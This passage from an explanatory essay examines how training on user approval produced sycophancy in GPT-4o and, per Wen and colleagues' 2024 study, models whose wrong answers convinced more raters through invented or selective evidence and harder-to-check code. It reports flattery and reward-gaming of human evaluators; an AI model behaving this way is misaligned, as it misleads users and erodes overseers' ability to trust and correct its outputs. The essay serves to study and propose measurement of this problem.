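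The formula above shows why the user test was a weak safeguard. Thumbs feedback had helped train the model, and OpenAI also used it to help decide whether to launch. If users' approval had pushed the model towards flattery, asking more users whether they approved was unlikely to reveal the problem. The testers' unease was less precise but more independent. Users could recognize the fault under some conditions, since their feedback after the launch helped expose it within three days. This was perhaps because many more of them had used the model by then, for longer and on more personal subjects.

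OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to its testers' judgment. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction changes what models are trained toward. The other measures mostly improve the final check, which can keep a bad model from reaching the public but doesn't prevent training from producing one.

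### Wrong answers that convince more people

The GPT-4o episode was an accident with several possible causes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran a controlled test of how training on approval affects accuracy. They compared models before and after preference-based training on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

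After the models were trained, people approved of more of their answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. People also became worse at judging the answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs. Some of the trained models' wrong answers came with invented or selective evidence, and some of their faulty programs were harder to read and check.

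Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. A mistake earns a higher score when the rater misses it, so training favors mistakes that are hard to see. The result is direct evidence that training can make raters less competent without changing the raters. A company that measured its raters' accuracy before training and assumed it would stay the same would overestimate how much it could trust them afterwards.

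The experiment used small models, far weaker than current ones, and its raters worked under tight time limits. More time, or a way to run a program on difficult cases, would have exposed some of the errors. But training on immediate feedback had a similar effect in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop a year later.

Hindsight simulation, AI critics and automatic tests can all make ratings depend more on correctness, which leaves less room for training to reward answers that only seem correct. But a program's tests may miss a fault that a user would find within a week, and an AI critic may overlook the same subtle error as the rater.

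The summaries of training data that Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't show how much influence approval still has on current models. The companies could make a more useful disclosure by repeating Wen and colleagues' measurement on each new model. They would give raters answers to the same questions from versions before and after training, and report how many wrong answers the raters accept from each version.
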